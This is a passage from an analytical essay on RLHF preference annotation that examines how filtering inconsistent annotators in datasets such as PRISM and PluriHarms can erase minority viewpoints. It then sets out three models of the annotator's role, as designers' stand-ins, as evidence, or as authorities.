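Annotators also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where one annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of the 44 cases in which the text was identical, the researchers judged that 25 showed no real preference and 14 showed one formed on the spot.

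It seems sensible to remove annotators like these. The finding that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts relies on a different measure, however. It comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Few of those ratings were repeats, so the researchers compared each annotator's ratings of different prompts on the same theme:

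$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their ratings picked at random}}.$$

Suppose two annotators each rate ten prompts about drugs and ten about weapons. The first thinks questions about drugs are harmless and those about weapons are dangerous, so she rates all the drug prompts 10 and all the weapon prompts 90, and her inconsistency is 0. The second cares only about whether a request would hurt someone other than the person asking, so he rates half of the prompts in each theme 10 and half 90, and his inconsistency is about 1. Both follow a clear rule and would give the same ratings next week, but a filter based on this measure would remove only the second annotator.

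The filter in PluriHarms removed the more inconsistent half of the annotators. They had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the others on average, so the filter mostly removed permissive people. If they were careless, removing them improved the data. Someone who clicks at random averages 50, which would look permissive if most of the prompts are harmful. But if many of them reasoned like the second annotator, the filter removed their point of view from the data. The inconsistency measure can't distinguish these cases. Demographics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably wouldn't remove a whole demographic group, but it could still remove a minority opinion shared by people of different ages and genders.

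For each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Drawing only from the consistent half of the annotators, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. If there were 150 prompts, the reported 18.6% would be the sum of these two counts, and keeping only the consistent half would have changed about 11% of verdicts. These counts also need a control that splits the annotators at random, to show how many verdicts change simply because half of the people are missing.

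Asking people the same question twice is a better test of consistency, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. But filtering on this test would still remove a larger share of a minority with mild preferences than of the majority. If minority members repeat their choices 70% of the time and majority members 80% of the time, dropping anyone who repeats fewer than 14 of 20 choices would remove about 39% of the minority and 9% of the majority. A minority that started as 20% of the annotators would end up as 14%. Researchers who know which group each annotator belongs to could detect this problem by comparing the groups' repeat rates before filtering.

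Consistency over a few days may not be enough either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' choices in the same direction, though they have not yet tested this.

### What annotators are for

Whether removing dissenters is a mistake depends on why a developer consults annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. The evidence can be about facts or about the community's views, and this distinction matters for minorities.

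| Annotators' role | What they do | What is wrong with leaving a group out |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins for the designers | Apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time for | Nothing, as long as the remaining annotators apply those standards well |
| Evidence about facts | Report what they can tell, such as whether a response would cause harm | Harms that only the group would notice are missed, and its knowledge is unfairly ignored |
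| Evidence about the community's views | Act as a sample of the population | The estimate is wrong, and the group is wronged by being misrepresented |
| Authorities | Decide on behalf of the population, like a small legislature | The group loses its fair say, and the annotators lose their claim to decide for everyone |

The right share of annotators from a small group depends on the annotators' role. If they are meant to show what a community thinks, a developer needs the group in proportion to its size. If they are meant to discover unexpected harms, a wide range of annotators matters more than exact proportions. If they have authority, there may be a case for giving a very small group more influence than its size would give it.

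Reversing voters' choices corrects their mistakes if they are stand-ins for the developer, but overrules them if they are authorities. On LMArena, voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these votes before training a reward model, and its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%.

OpenAI took the first view in its 2022 project, stating that it was aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers". Coyne places the group-robust method of Ramesh and colleagues in the authority category because they defend it as a way to treat all groups equitably. Coyne mainly objects to mixing the roles without noticing. A company that presents its annotators as representatives of the public, but selects them for agreement with its staff, appears to share responsibility while keeping it.

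Even if annotators are authorities, outvoting a minority isn't automatically unfair. Majority rule is a common way to settle disagreements, and Coyne notes that it is easier to justify when people who lose one vote have a chance to win others. A simulated group with a fixed minority rule has no such chance because it loses every disputed pair. In the human data, real minorities often seem less fixed. Someone who is outvoted on bulleted lists may be with the majority on jokes. People who are outvoted on most of the questions they care about have the strongest complaint, and finding them requires following the same annotators across many topics.
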